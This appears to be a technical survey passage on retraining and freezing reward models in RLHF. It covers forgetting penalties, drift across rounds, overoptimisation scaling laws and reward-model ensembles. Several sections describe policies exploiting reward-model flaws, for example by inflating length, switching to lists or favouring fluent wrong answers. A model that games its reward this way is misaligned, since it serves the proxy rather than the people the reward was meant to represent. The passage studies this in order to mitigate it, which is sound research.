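The evidence from language models is less encouraging. Bhandari and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, but accuracy on helpfulness still fell by almost 11 points after harmlessness training. A rank limit restricts the number of directions in which the weights can change, but not the size of the change. Marta and colleagues acknowledge that low-rank updates may also be too limited when a model needs large changes.

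### Distance between predictions

Distillation trains the new reward model to reproduce the earlier one's predicted probabilities. On the original human comparisons, this resembles replay, but the targets are those probabilities instead of the human choices. If a person chose B and the earlier model gave A a 60% chance, replay pushes the new model's prediction toward B, while distillation holds A's probability at 60%. Distillation also works on new outputs without labels, but the earlier model's predictions there are extrapolations, which the new model is trained to keep.

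COPR (2023) applied the idea to policies. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks, each with ranked answers. For every prompt, they computed target probabilities for the answers by combining the previous policy's probabilities with a fixed bonus for each place in the ranking. If the previous policy gave two answers equal probability and the KL coefficient is 1, the better answer's target is 73%. During later tasks, a penalty keeps the policy near these old targets on a small stored sample of earlier prompts. Repeated DPO training on the same stored pairs would keep widening the gap between the answers, but training toward the fixed target in this example stops widening it once the better answer reaches 73%.

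A second paper on the method, *COPR* (2024), compares weight, prediction and gradient penalties. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer questions helpfully and harmlessly, then to summarise Reddit posts, then to write positive film reviews. Other models scored its outputs from 0 to 1. The last column shows the average drop in score on the two earlier tasks.

| Method | Average score after all three tasks | Drop on earlier tasks |
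|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| Squared weight distance | 0.728 | 0.024 |
| EWC | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| Matching earlier predictions | 0.732 | 0.017 |
| Gradient projection | 0.740 | 0.013 |
| COPR | 0.774 | 0.029 |

All the penalties reduced forgetting, and the plain weight penalty reduced it least. EWC, prediction matching and gradient projection are too close to rank with confidence. COPR scored highest but forgot more than any other method designed to limit forgetting. The comparison is uneven because COPR also used the ranking of answers to each prompt, while the other methods learned only from the best answer. COPR's targets derive from human rankings in the question-answering and summary tasks, but the experiment trained policies, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

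COPR also adjusts the weight $\mu$ on each old task during training, raising it when the policy's distance from that task's targets exceeds a set tolerance and lowering it when the distance is below that tolerance. Fixing the weight at 1 lowered the average score from 0.774 to 0.761, and removing the penalty lowered it to 0.700.

CREAM, a 2024 method for language models that label their own outputs, regularises training by comparing the current model with the previous round's model. Both models rank the same answers, and the more their rankings agree, the more weight the current model's labels receive. For example, five answers make ten pairs, and if the models order eight of those pairs the same way, their consistency is 0.8. Training then gives a weight of 0.8 to the current model's label and 0.2 to its reverse, which limits the margin to $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. Consistency depends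 only on the order of the answers, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores does not change it.

If both rounds make the same mistake, the consistency is 1 and the self-label gets full weight. Shared mistakes are likely because one model is a lightly retrained copy of the other. CREAM's starting model learned from human-written example answers, not human comparisons, so agreement between rounds shows only that the model is stable.

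### Distance between hidden representations

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* proposes ANCHOR, a method that penalises changes in the hidden states that the scoring layer takes as input. A frozen copy of the original language model processes the same answer as the reward model. The penalty is the squared difference between the two models' final hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens and the state's dimensions.

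The frozen copy predates any reward training. It has no scoring layer and has not learned to score outputs from human comparisons. (Meta did train the Llama version on preference data, but to teach it to write answers.) ANCHOR therefore preserves a language model's general representations rather than an earlier reward model's judgements.

Its experiments resemble a round of training on machine labels. A small reward model was trained on the original labels for half of a dataset and then labelled the other half. A larger reward model was trained on those machine labels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, and tested on HelpSteer3 and two datasets not used in training.

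| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that made the labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Large model, no penalty | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Large model, squared weight distance | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| Large model, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model, original labels, no penalty | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The most important gain is on Anthropic's data, where accuracy rose by almost 7 points on 2,332 human-labelled pairs. All the large models here trained with low-rank updates at rank 16, so the rank limit was not enough for them to transfer well. Reducing the rank to 8 raised accuracy on Anthropic's data only from 54.4% to 55.8%.

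ANCHOR's advantage over a weight penalty is less certain. A penalty a tenth as strong as the one in the table came close to ANCHOR on both datasets, reaching 59.1% on Anthropic's data and 71.5% on UltraFeedback.

Replacing the original labels with machine labels lowered scores on unseen datasets by 1.15 points without a penalty and by 0.23 points with ANCHOR, averaged over all the datasets and both model families. The smaller drop doesn't show that ANCHOR corrected the labels, because the model trained on the original labels had no penalty, and adding one might have improved it too.

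With Qwen models, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on the same transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's data. The large model scored 59.4% with no penalty, 56.8% with ANCHOR, and 54.3% with a penalty a hundred times stronger. Making the Llama model's penalty a hundred times stronger also cut its accuracy on Anthropic's data, from 61.2% to 58.2%. The weakest of the three strengths tested was best or tied for best in all nine comparisons, so the ideal strength could be weaker still.

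Penalising changes in hidden states also leaves the scoring layer unconstrained. If every weight in that layer changed sign, all the rankings would reverse, but the hidden states would stay the same and the penalty would be zero. To preserve human judgements, a team could use its first-round reward model as the frozen copy and add a penalty on margins, though the ANCHOR experiments include neither.

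### Restricting the direction of each step

*HPSv3++* (2026) takes a reward model for images, HPSv3, and extends it to pictures from a newer generator, Qwen-Image. HPSv3 had learned from human comparisons, and people labelled the new pairs as well. The method, orthogonal gradient descent, compares two gradients at every training step. One, $g_{\text{new}}$, comes from a batch of new comparisons and the other, $g_{\text{ref}}$, from a batch of the original ones. If their inner product is positive, the update uses $g_{\text{new}}$ unchanged. Otherwise it removes the part that conflicts:

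$$g = g_{\text{new}} - c\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $c$ is the inner product divided by the squared length of the reference gradient.

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{new}} = (3, -5)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (1, 1)$. The inner product is −2 and the squared length of $g_{\text{ref}}$ is 2, so $c$ is −1 and the update uses $(3,-5) + (1,1) = (4,-4)$. This vector is at right angles to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so a very small step along it leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged.

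The reference gradient comes from the human labels, not from HPSv3's predictions, so the projection doesn't preserve HPSv3's mistakes. But the original comparisons can only block changes. When the gradients agree, the update uses only the new one, and the projection does nothing to restore accuracy the model has already lost on old pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original human comparisons and on two kinds of new ones.

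| Reward model | Original comparisons | New, on appearance | New, on following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 on the new base model | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After training with projection | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After a further stage | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

The model gained 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new comparisons and lost 1.1 on the old ones. That is a good result, but it isn't clear that the projection is responsible. *HPSv3++* reports no run without it, and the model passed through the new data only once, at a very low learning rate, which would limit forgetting anyway. The paper also reports no run with ordinary replay, which needs the same old pairs and similar computation.

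The jump to 86.7% came from the further stage, which trained on unlabelled pictures from generators of different strengths, using a loss that ranked pictures across generators. Some of the gain may have come from learning to recognise the stronger generator. Still, human judgements showed that the complete method improved on HPSv3. In a test with 100 prompts, 12 annotators preferred pictures from a policy trained against the final reward model to those from one trained against HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons.

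Protecting old comparisons did not keep the scale of the scores steady on new outputs. During the projection stage, the typical spread of scores among pictures for one prompt rose from 3.53 to 3.65 for an old generator, but from 2.79 to 5.63 for Qwen-Image. In policy training, doubling the spread weakens the KL penalty by half, which here would happen only for the new generator. The further stage adds a penalty on the spread, which keeps it between 0.85 and 1.15 times the earlier model's at the start of policy training, and between 1.1 and 1.6 times at the end. Adding a constant to the scores or reversing their order leaves the spread unchanged, so this penalty controls the scale of the scores but not how they rank the pictures.

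### How small moves add up

Consider a pair on which people prefer A, and a first-round reward model that gives A a margin of 1. In every later round, machine labels favour B and would on their own lead to a margin of −1. If both the loss on the new labels and the penalty are squared distances, the reward model settles at

$$m = \frac{-1 + \mu\, m_{\text{ref}}}{1 + \mu}$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin under the reference model. With $\mu = 3$, the penalty counts three times as much as the labels. The table compares a reference that moves, because each round uses the reward model from the round before, with one that stays fixed at the first round.

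| Later round | Margin, moving reference | Predicted share preferring A | Margin, fixed reference | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 53% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | −0.16 | 46% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | −0.37 | 41% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 5 | −0.53 | 37% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 10 | −0.89 | 29% | 0.50 | 62% |

With the moving reference, the ranking reverses in the third round, and by the tenth the machine labels have almost completely replaced the human judgement. The penalty only delays this. Each move is smaller than the last (0.50, then 0.38, then 0.28), so a developer who checked only the distance from the previous round would conclude that the reward model was becoming more stable, although the distance from the first round would show the problem.

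CREAM's reference moves in this way, while ANCHOR's is fixed. COPR (2024) combines fixed targets with a tolerance that is reset for each new task. It warns that fitting one target after another gradually takes the policy away from the earlier ones, so it stores each task's target and never changes it. But it sets the tolerance for each old task to the policy's distance from that target when the current task begins, so any drift from the target during one task is accepted in the next.

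If a team merges each round's low-rank update into the weights before training the next, four rounds at rank 16 can produce a total change of rank 64. If it instead discards the old update and trains a new one on the frozen first-round weights, the total change stays at rank 16.

Gradient projection has a similar weakness within a single round. The projection stage of *HPSv3++* took about 3,000 steps. Each step barely worsened the model's fit to one batch of old comparisons, judged at its current weights, but small errors could build up, and nothing pulled the weights back towards their starting values. The optimiser also rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its step may not be orthogonal to $g_{\text{ref}}$ even when the projected gradient is.

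### When the earlier model is wrong

The same arithmetic favours the moving reference if the first-round reward model made a mistake. Suppose A is the fluent wrong answer about the Electoral College, the first-round margin of 1 in its favour is an error, and the new labels favouring B come from people who checked the figures. With $\mu = 3$ and a fixed reference, the reward model still prefers A with probability 62% in every round, however many correct labels arrive. With the moving reference, it switches to B in the third round.

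A penalty can't distinguish drift from correction, because both move the new model away from the earlier one. In this example, a fixed reference allows the ranking to change only if $\mu$ is below 1. If the first-round margin had been 3, as it might be for a confident error, $\mu$ would have to be below one third. The errors that the earlier model was most confident about are therefore the hardest to correct.

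The earlier model can also block corrections before training begins. *HPSv3++* used HPSv3 and another AI model to check the new human labels, and discarded a label if both models disagreed with it. This probably removed many careless labels. It would also have removed correct labels wherever HPSv3 had a flaw that the other model shared, which are the ones an updated reward model needs most. Because the test pairs went through the same check, the reported accuracy on new comparisons leaves out some of the cases most likely to reveal a shared flaw.

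When people label the new outputs, a team can reduce the problem by applying the margin penalty only to the original human comparisons, so that the earlier model's guesses about unfamiliar outputs don't constrain the refreshed model. When a machine labels them, the refreshed model can still learn the machine's errors on those outputs under this approach. Extending the penalty to the new outputs would slow this, but only by tying the reward model to predictions that no person has checked.

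## Keeping a frozen reward model as a reference

A frozen reference is used after the refreshed reward model has been trained, whereas a margin penalty acts during training. The team trains one reward model, $r_0$, on the original human comparisons, stores it, and scores outputs with both $r_0$ and the refreshed model $r_t$ in every later round. This needs no new labels and only one extra scoring pass per output. But $r_0$ was trained only on comparisons of old outputs, so it becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

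### Adding the frozen score

The simplest use is a weighted sum, which the policy pursues in place of $r_t$ alone:

$$R(x,y) = (1-w)\,r_t(x,y) + w\,r_0(x,y)$$

Suppose machine labels have led the refreshed model to score A 2 points above B, while the frozen model scores B 1 point above A. If the frozen model has weight $w$ and the refreshed model has weight $1 - w$, the combined margin in favour of A is $2 - 3w$, so B scores higher only if $w$ exceeds 2/3. At $w = 0.5$ the policy still gets more reward for writing A, but by 0.5 points instead of 2.

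The right weight depends on the scale of the scores. If the refreshed model's margins double in the next round, the combined margin becomes $4 - 5w$ and $w$ has to exceed 0.8, so a team that left $w$ at 0.7 would lose the protection.

### Fixing the scale

A constant set of outputs, scored by both models each round, can correct for this. Let $m_0$ and $m_t$ be the two models' average scores on the set, and $s_0$ and $s_t$ the typical spread of their scores among answers to the same prompt. The rescaled score is

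$$\tilde r_t(x,y) = m_0 + \frac{s_0}{s_t}\big(r_t(x,y) - m_t\big)$$

If the refreshed model's rewards have a spread of 3 and the frozen model's have a spread of 1.5, rescaling the refreshed rewards to the frozen spread halves every margin and keeps the KL penalty at its old strength relative to the reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a similar correction to compare reward models after training. They shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's outputs averaged zero, then multiplied the scores by the factor that minimized cross-entropy loss on held-out labels from a gold model. A team could instead choose the factor using held-out human comparisons, which would tie the scale to people's choices rather than to $r_0$.

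Either way, the correction applies only to outputs like those in the set. In the HPSv3++ experiment, the spread of scores doubled only on the new generator's pictures, so a rescaling fitted to the old generator's pictures would have barely changed it.

### Vetoes

A veto uses the frozen model only to reject answers. The policy receives $r_t(x,y)$ if $r_0(x,y)$ is at least a floor $f(x)$, and a fixed low score otherwise. The floor should vary by prompt because the zero point of the scores can vary by prompt. A team could store 100 of the starting policy's answers to each prompt and set the floor at the tenth-lowest score the frozen model gives them.

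Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed drug because they feel better. In the original comparisons, people consistently rejected answers that told patients to stop. Machine labels in later rounds favoured decisive answers, so the refreshed model gives 3.1 to "yes, stop today" and 1.8 to advice to ring the prescriber first. The frozen model gives the first answer −2.4, which is below the floor of −1, so the veto removes it.

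Suppose a user asks for a mathematical proof. The early policy's long answers mostly rambled, so people preferred short ones and the frozen model learned to penalize length. A later policy writes a long proof that is complete and correct, and people would prefer it to anything in the original data. The frozen model scores it at −1.3, so the veto blocks it and the policy learns to stop writing such proofs. The refreshed model can't override the veto, however high it scores the proof, whereas in a weighted sum a high enough score could outweigh the frozen model's.

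The policy can also easily get past a veto with a bad answer that the frozen model scores above the floor. None of the experiments described below tested a veto, so it is unknown how many good answers one would reject for each bad answer it caught.

### Why freezing does not secure grounding

A frozen reward model always gives the same output the same score, but the policy keeps producing different outputs. Meta's September 2024 reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing even though its weights did not change.

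The frozen model also keeps its original errors. If it scores the fluent wrong answer about the Electoral College above the correct one, as Bai and colleagues' reward models did, any sensible veto based on its scores will let the wrong answer through, and the frozen model will raise that answer's score in every round. Each round of policy training then gives the policy another chance to exploit the same flaw.

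### How far a policy can be optimised against a fixed reward model

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, and held out 10% as a test set. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then froze them. They optimised against these frozen models with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

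They defined distance as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. For example, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.5 after 55 nats and returns to zero after about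 400.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at very short distances, where its slope is infinite.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the falling term, whose coefficient is $\beta$, mostly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. Ackermann and colleagues later gave the same explanation in statistical terms. In the scaling-law experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not improve the gold score it reached at a given distance from the initial policy.

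The law also predicts what retraining should gain. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal legs, with a new reward model for each, the gold score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

A frozen reward model corresponds to $k = 1$. In the example above, the policy lost its whole gain at 400 nats, but it would have had a gold score of 5.6 if it had covered that distance in four legs. The formula assumes that distances add up and that every new reward model is as good on its own leg as the first was. Fresh human labels might make the new models that good, but machine labels may not. Wolf and colleagues saw a collapse after one round and none after four, which fits the prediction, but they restarted the policy each round, so the distances did not add up as the formula requires.

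### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. GPT-4 judged the win rates used to measure quality.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that the gain $G$, in standard deviations of the gold score, satisfies

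$$G \le \sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term reproduces the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had observed. The second is a ceiling set by the data. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 20,000 comparisons could support no further gain beyond about 10.6 nats. That figure doesn't carry over to PPO runs, which use far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, but a frozen reward model has a fixed $M$ and therefore a fixed ceiling.

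Raising the ceiling takes a lot of data, because increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score for the smallest reward model, compared with 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for larger reward models trained on noiseless labels.

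The theorem predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues found a decline. The proof uses a reward model that gives each answer its expected gold score, given the labels, so optimising harder against it never lowers the gold score on average. Real reward models extrapolate badly, which the theorem does not account for. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, and they did not test human preferences.

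Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to which reward model to freeze. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies against fixed reward models, which were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered directly. The reasoning models were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but the direct ones produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning model trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

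Gold ratings also peaked and then fell, in one run from 803 to 501. With reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These findings are compatible, since a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

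The gold judge in this study was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, and its ratings of the policies' stories may be unreliable. In one highly rated configuration, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A different AI judge preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

### When a fixed reward holds up

The harm from freezing a reward model can depend on a single feature. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward is a classifier that uses eight features, including length, to distinguish a policy's answers from demonstrations. When the classifier was frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The policy beat a standard instruction-tuned model in 58.1% of comparisons, versus 85.8% when the classifier kept updating. Without the length feature, the policy won 83.7% of comparisons with a frozen classifier and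 84.6% with an updating one, so freezing did almost no harm once the policy could no longer exploit length.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a fixed reward that stayed accurate during policy training. Its judge, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct, was calibrated once and then frozen for 100 training steps. All 25,600 answers were also checked against answer keys. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so it never overstated that accuracy. This is encouraging, but the run was short and the tasks had right answers, whereas a judge of human preference has much less to check against.

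Fixed references have failed in related systems too. *Dr. Free* (2026) trains one model to write search questions and another to answer them, with a third "anchor" model that helps set the reward for the questions. Keeping the original anchor in the second round gave the answering model a higher training reward, but its validation score fell from 0.363 to 0.243. With an updated anchor, the score fell from 0.378 to 0.373. In video generation, *CoRe* (2026) found that the gap between average scores for generated and real videos grew under a fixed reward and stayed near zero under one trained alongside the generator. A team training a text model could track a similar gap between average scores for the policy's outputs and for the team's constant set. A growing gap would be a reason to look at the outputs, though it could also mean they had improved.

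### Freezing part of a reward model

Some methods freeze one component and let others change. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) adds a small learned score, weighted by 0.3, to an ordinary reward model's score. The scorer reads hidden states from a frozen copy of the policy made before reinforcement learning or, in an alternative version, from the policy being trained. The frozen version had a win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 87.1% for the alternative, and its scorer's output varied about 43 times less over 1,000 training steps.

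The frozen part here is an encoder, which turns text into hidden states and has learned nothing from human comparisons. Chu also fixed the small scorer's weights in both versions, so with the evolving encoder, the scorer received different representations from those it was trained on. Its worse performance in that version is unsurprising. The experiment shows that a fixed scorer works best with the encoder it was trained on, but it provides little evidence about whether to freeze or retrain a reward model. R2M also uses the changing policy's hidden states, but it avoids this mismatch by continuing to train its scoring layer.

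Chu argues that the added score leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof treats the term for the finished answer as independent of the policy, but the policy generates that answer, so the guarantee doesn't hold in general. A frozen reference shouldn't leave the best policy unchanged anyway, because its purpose is to change which outputs the policy learns to prefer.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DCRL*, freeze part of the instructions. Their reward model is a language model that scores answers against a rubric with three layers:

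- "Axioms" never change. They tell the model to put correctness above style, for example, and to ignore length.
- "Theorems" change only when training moves to a new domain, such as from mathematics to code.
- "Corollaries" change during training, and the reward model rewrites them itself.

The wording of the axioms is the only part of the method that stays fixed permanently. At the end of every epoch, the method overwrites the reward model's weights with the policy's, so the way the reward model applies the axioms can change. Sun and colleagues prove that the reward model stays close to the policy, but this doesn't show that its judgments are accurate. If the policy learns something false, the reward model copied from it will grade answers using the same error.

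A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 21.1% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, against 14.3% with a static reward model and 13.9% with hand-written rules. On a code benchmark, the scores were 36.8%, 32.6% and 26.2%, respectively. The ablations also replace the evolving rubric with a static reward model or with rules. None of them removes the axioms or lets them change, so it is unknown how much the fixed axioms contribute.

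Neither method was tested against human labels. Chu's reward model was trained on AI labels from UltraFeedback, and the win rates came from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. Sun and colleagues scored their models with answer keys and unit tests.

### What disagreement can show

The last use of a frozen model is to flag pairs on which it and the refreshed model part. If $m_0$ and $m_t$ are their margins for the same pair, a team can flag the pair when the margins have opposite signs and

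$$|\sigma(m_t) - \sigma(m_0)| > \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.3$, margins of 1.5 and −0.5 trigger a flag because the predicted preferences are 82% and 38%. Two predictions near 50% do not, even if the models rank the pair differently.

When two models rank a pair in opposite orders, exactly one of them matches any given human label. If the frozen model's accuracy is $a_0$, the refreshed model's is $a_t$, and they rank a share $D$ of pairs differently, the refreshed model is right on this fraction of those pairs:

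$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_t - a_0}{2D}$$

A team that has only the scores of an old and a new reward model cannot tell which is right more often when they disagree. On Meta's December pairs, the September model had an accuracy of 57.5%, and the December model, which had learned from new human labels, had 74.2%. If they disagreed on 40% of pairs, the December model was right in 71% of the disagreements. With one policy, the reward model that Wang and colleagues retrained on its own labels lost 0.9 points of agreement with human votes. If the old and retrained versions disagreed on 10% of pairs, the old one was right in about 55% of the disagreements.

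The two models can also agree and both be wrong. In the Meta example, both models would contradict the annotator on 14% of all pairs, and the December model alone would do so on another 12%. More than half of the December model's mismatches would therefore go unflagged. Some of those are noise in the labels, but others may be errors that both models learned from the same comparisons. A flag shows that one model is wrong about what a person would choose, but it takes a human label to find out which one.

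## Ensembles of reward models from different rounds

A team that stores the reward models from all rounds can score each new output with every model and train the policy on a combination of the scores. This extends the weighted sum of a frozen and a refreshed model to $k$ models, from $r_1$ in the first round to $r_k$ in the latest. Combining the scores reduces errors that only a few models make, but not errors they all make. The older models may also be little better than guessing on text the policy has only recently learned to write.

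### Four ways to combine reward models

The simplest combination is the mean score:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y)$$

Worst-case optimisation trains the policy on the lowest score:

$$R_{\min}(x,y) = \min_{i}\, r_i(x,y)$$

Another option is to start from the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement, which is the variance of the scores times a coefficient $\rho$:

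$$R_{\text{pen}}(x,y) = R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) - \rho\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)\big)^2$$

If three models score an answer at 2 and one scores it at −2, the mean is 1 and the minimum is −2. With $\rho = 0.5$, the penalised mean (the mean minus $\rho$ times the variance) is −0.5. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that a policy can still exploit the mean if a single member overrates an output, while the minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. But under the minimum, a good answer gets a low score if even one member underrates it.

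Weight averaging combines the models themselves. If $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of the reward model from round $i$, a single model with weights

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

scores the outputs.

The three methods that combine scores need $k$ models in memory and $k$ scoring passes for every output. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 14 gigabytes, so four rounds need 56 gigabytes and ten need 140. A weight-averaged model needs 14 gigabytes and one pass, however many rounds go into it. None of the four methods requires extra training, because each round has already produced its reward model.

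Members can also share most of their weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles with one common network and several scoring layers, and others that give each member its own low-rank update. In a comparison it cites, the low-rank version prevented overoptimisation better. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) still considers the extra memory and computation of low-rank ensembles a burden. A method such as R2M, which retrains only a scoring layer and a small module, could keep every round's version with almost no extra storage, but all its members would share the flaws of the frozen network.

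### What ensembles achieve within one round

Most of the evidence comes from ensembles trained in a single round. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial scoring layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and scored the results. With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the gain was about 75%. Using the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation with the noisy labels, but using the minimum or a penalised mean did not.

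PPO was harder to control. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough for them, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final score. During PPO with noisy labels, disagreement among the members grew by a factor of about 2.5 under the mean but only by about 20% under the penalised mean, so the policy trained on the mean was evidently shifting toward answers that some members overrated. Four members worked better than three, and a fifth added little.

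Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons and reached less favourable conclusions. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, each with a different seed. This let them compare ensembles of five models from the same pretraining run with ensembles whose members each came from a different run.

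The table gives results for the mean score. The win rates are the percentage of answers that beat the starting policy's when 3-billion-parameter reward models choose the best of 64 summaries or 32 chat replies. The last two columns show the average score of summaries after reinforcement learning against 220-million-parameter reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons evaluated all the results.

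| Reward model | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, chat | Score, KL coefficient 0.1 | Score, KL coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3 | 77.9 | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 | 80.5 | −0.39 | −1.31 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0 | 81.6 | −0.37 | −0.82 |

Weakening the KL penalty caused overoptimisation, lowering scores in every case. The drop was about a third as large with an ensemble from five pretraining runs as with a single model. With larger reward models, this judge's scores did not decline for ensembles from separate pretraining runs. Scores from a separate language model that had not trained on the comparisons showed more overoptimisation, so the table probably understates it for all three methods.

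Eisenstein and colleagues also found faults that no ensemble removed. In the human comparisons, about 8% of the chat replies were lists, and the share was roughly the same among chosen and rejected replies. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. On the summary task, the average length doubled. The reward models in the ensemble all gave these features high scores, so neither their average score nor their disagreement revealed a problem.

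Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of up to ten reward models. Averaging does not usually work for networks trained separately from scratch, but these reward models all came from one pretrained language model, which kept their weights close enough for the average to be at least as accurate as a typical member. On summaries, a policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, by the paper's automatic measure of preference. Averaging more models delayed the eventual fall in quality.

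Ramé and colleagues found that weight averaging also reduced the influence of corrupted labels, while averaging scores did not. They explain that averaging weights preserves patterns that all the members learned and weakens those that only some did. A two-layer model shows how this could happen. Suppose one layer detects a feature and the next converts it into a score, and that one of four members has learned both steps while the others have learned neither. Averaging the scores leaves a quarter of the feature's effect, whereas averaging the weights leaves a quarter of the strength in each layer, and so a sixteenth of the effect.

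This is useful if the feature is a memorised mistake. But if a loop trains on human comparisons in round one and on machine labels in rounds two to four, the feature that only one member has learned could be a human judgement. Weight averaging might then suppress that judgement more strongly than averaging the scores would, while preserving a machine bias common to the later rounds. The two-layer model is much simpler than a real network, and the WARM experiments did not test this situation.

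### Members from different seeds and from different rounds

When ensemble members differ only by random seed, their disagreement shows how much the training data leave undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models in each setting, and these were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points or less. But when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run picked the same one 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models from different runs.

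Ensemble members from different rounds have also trained on different outputs, and perhaps on labels from different people. If $r_1$ and $r_4$ disagree about an answer, $r_1$'s score may be unreliable because it never trained on anything similar, $r_4$ may have learned a correction from new human labels, or $r_4$ may have drifted. The variance can be identical in all three cases, so a disagreement penalty discourages answers that the reward model has learned to score more accurately as well as those it now scores less accurately.

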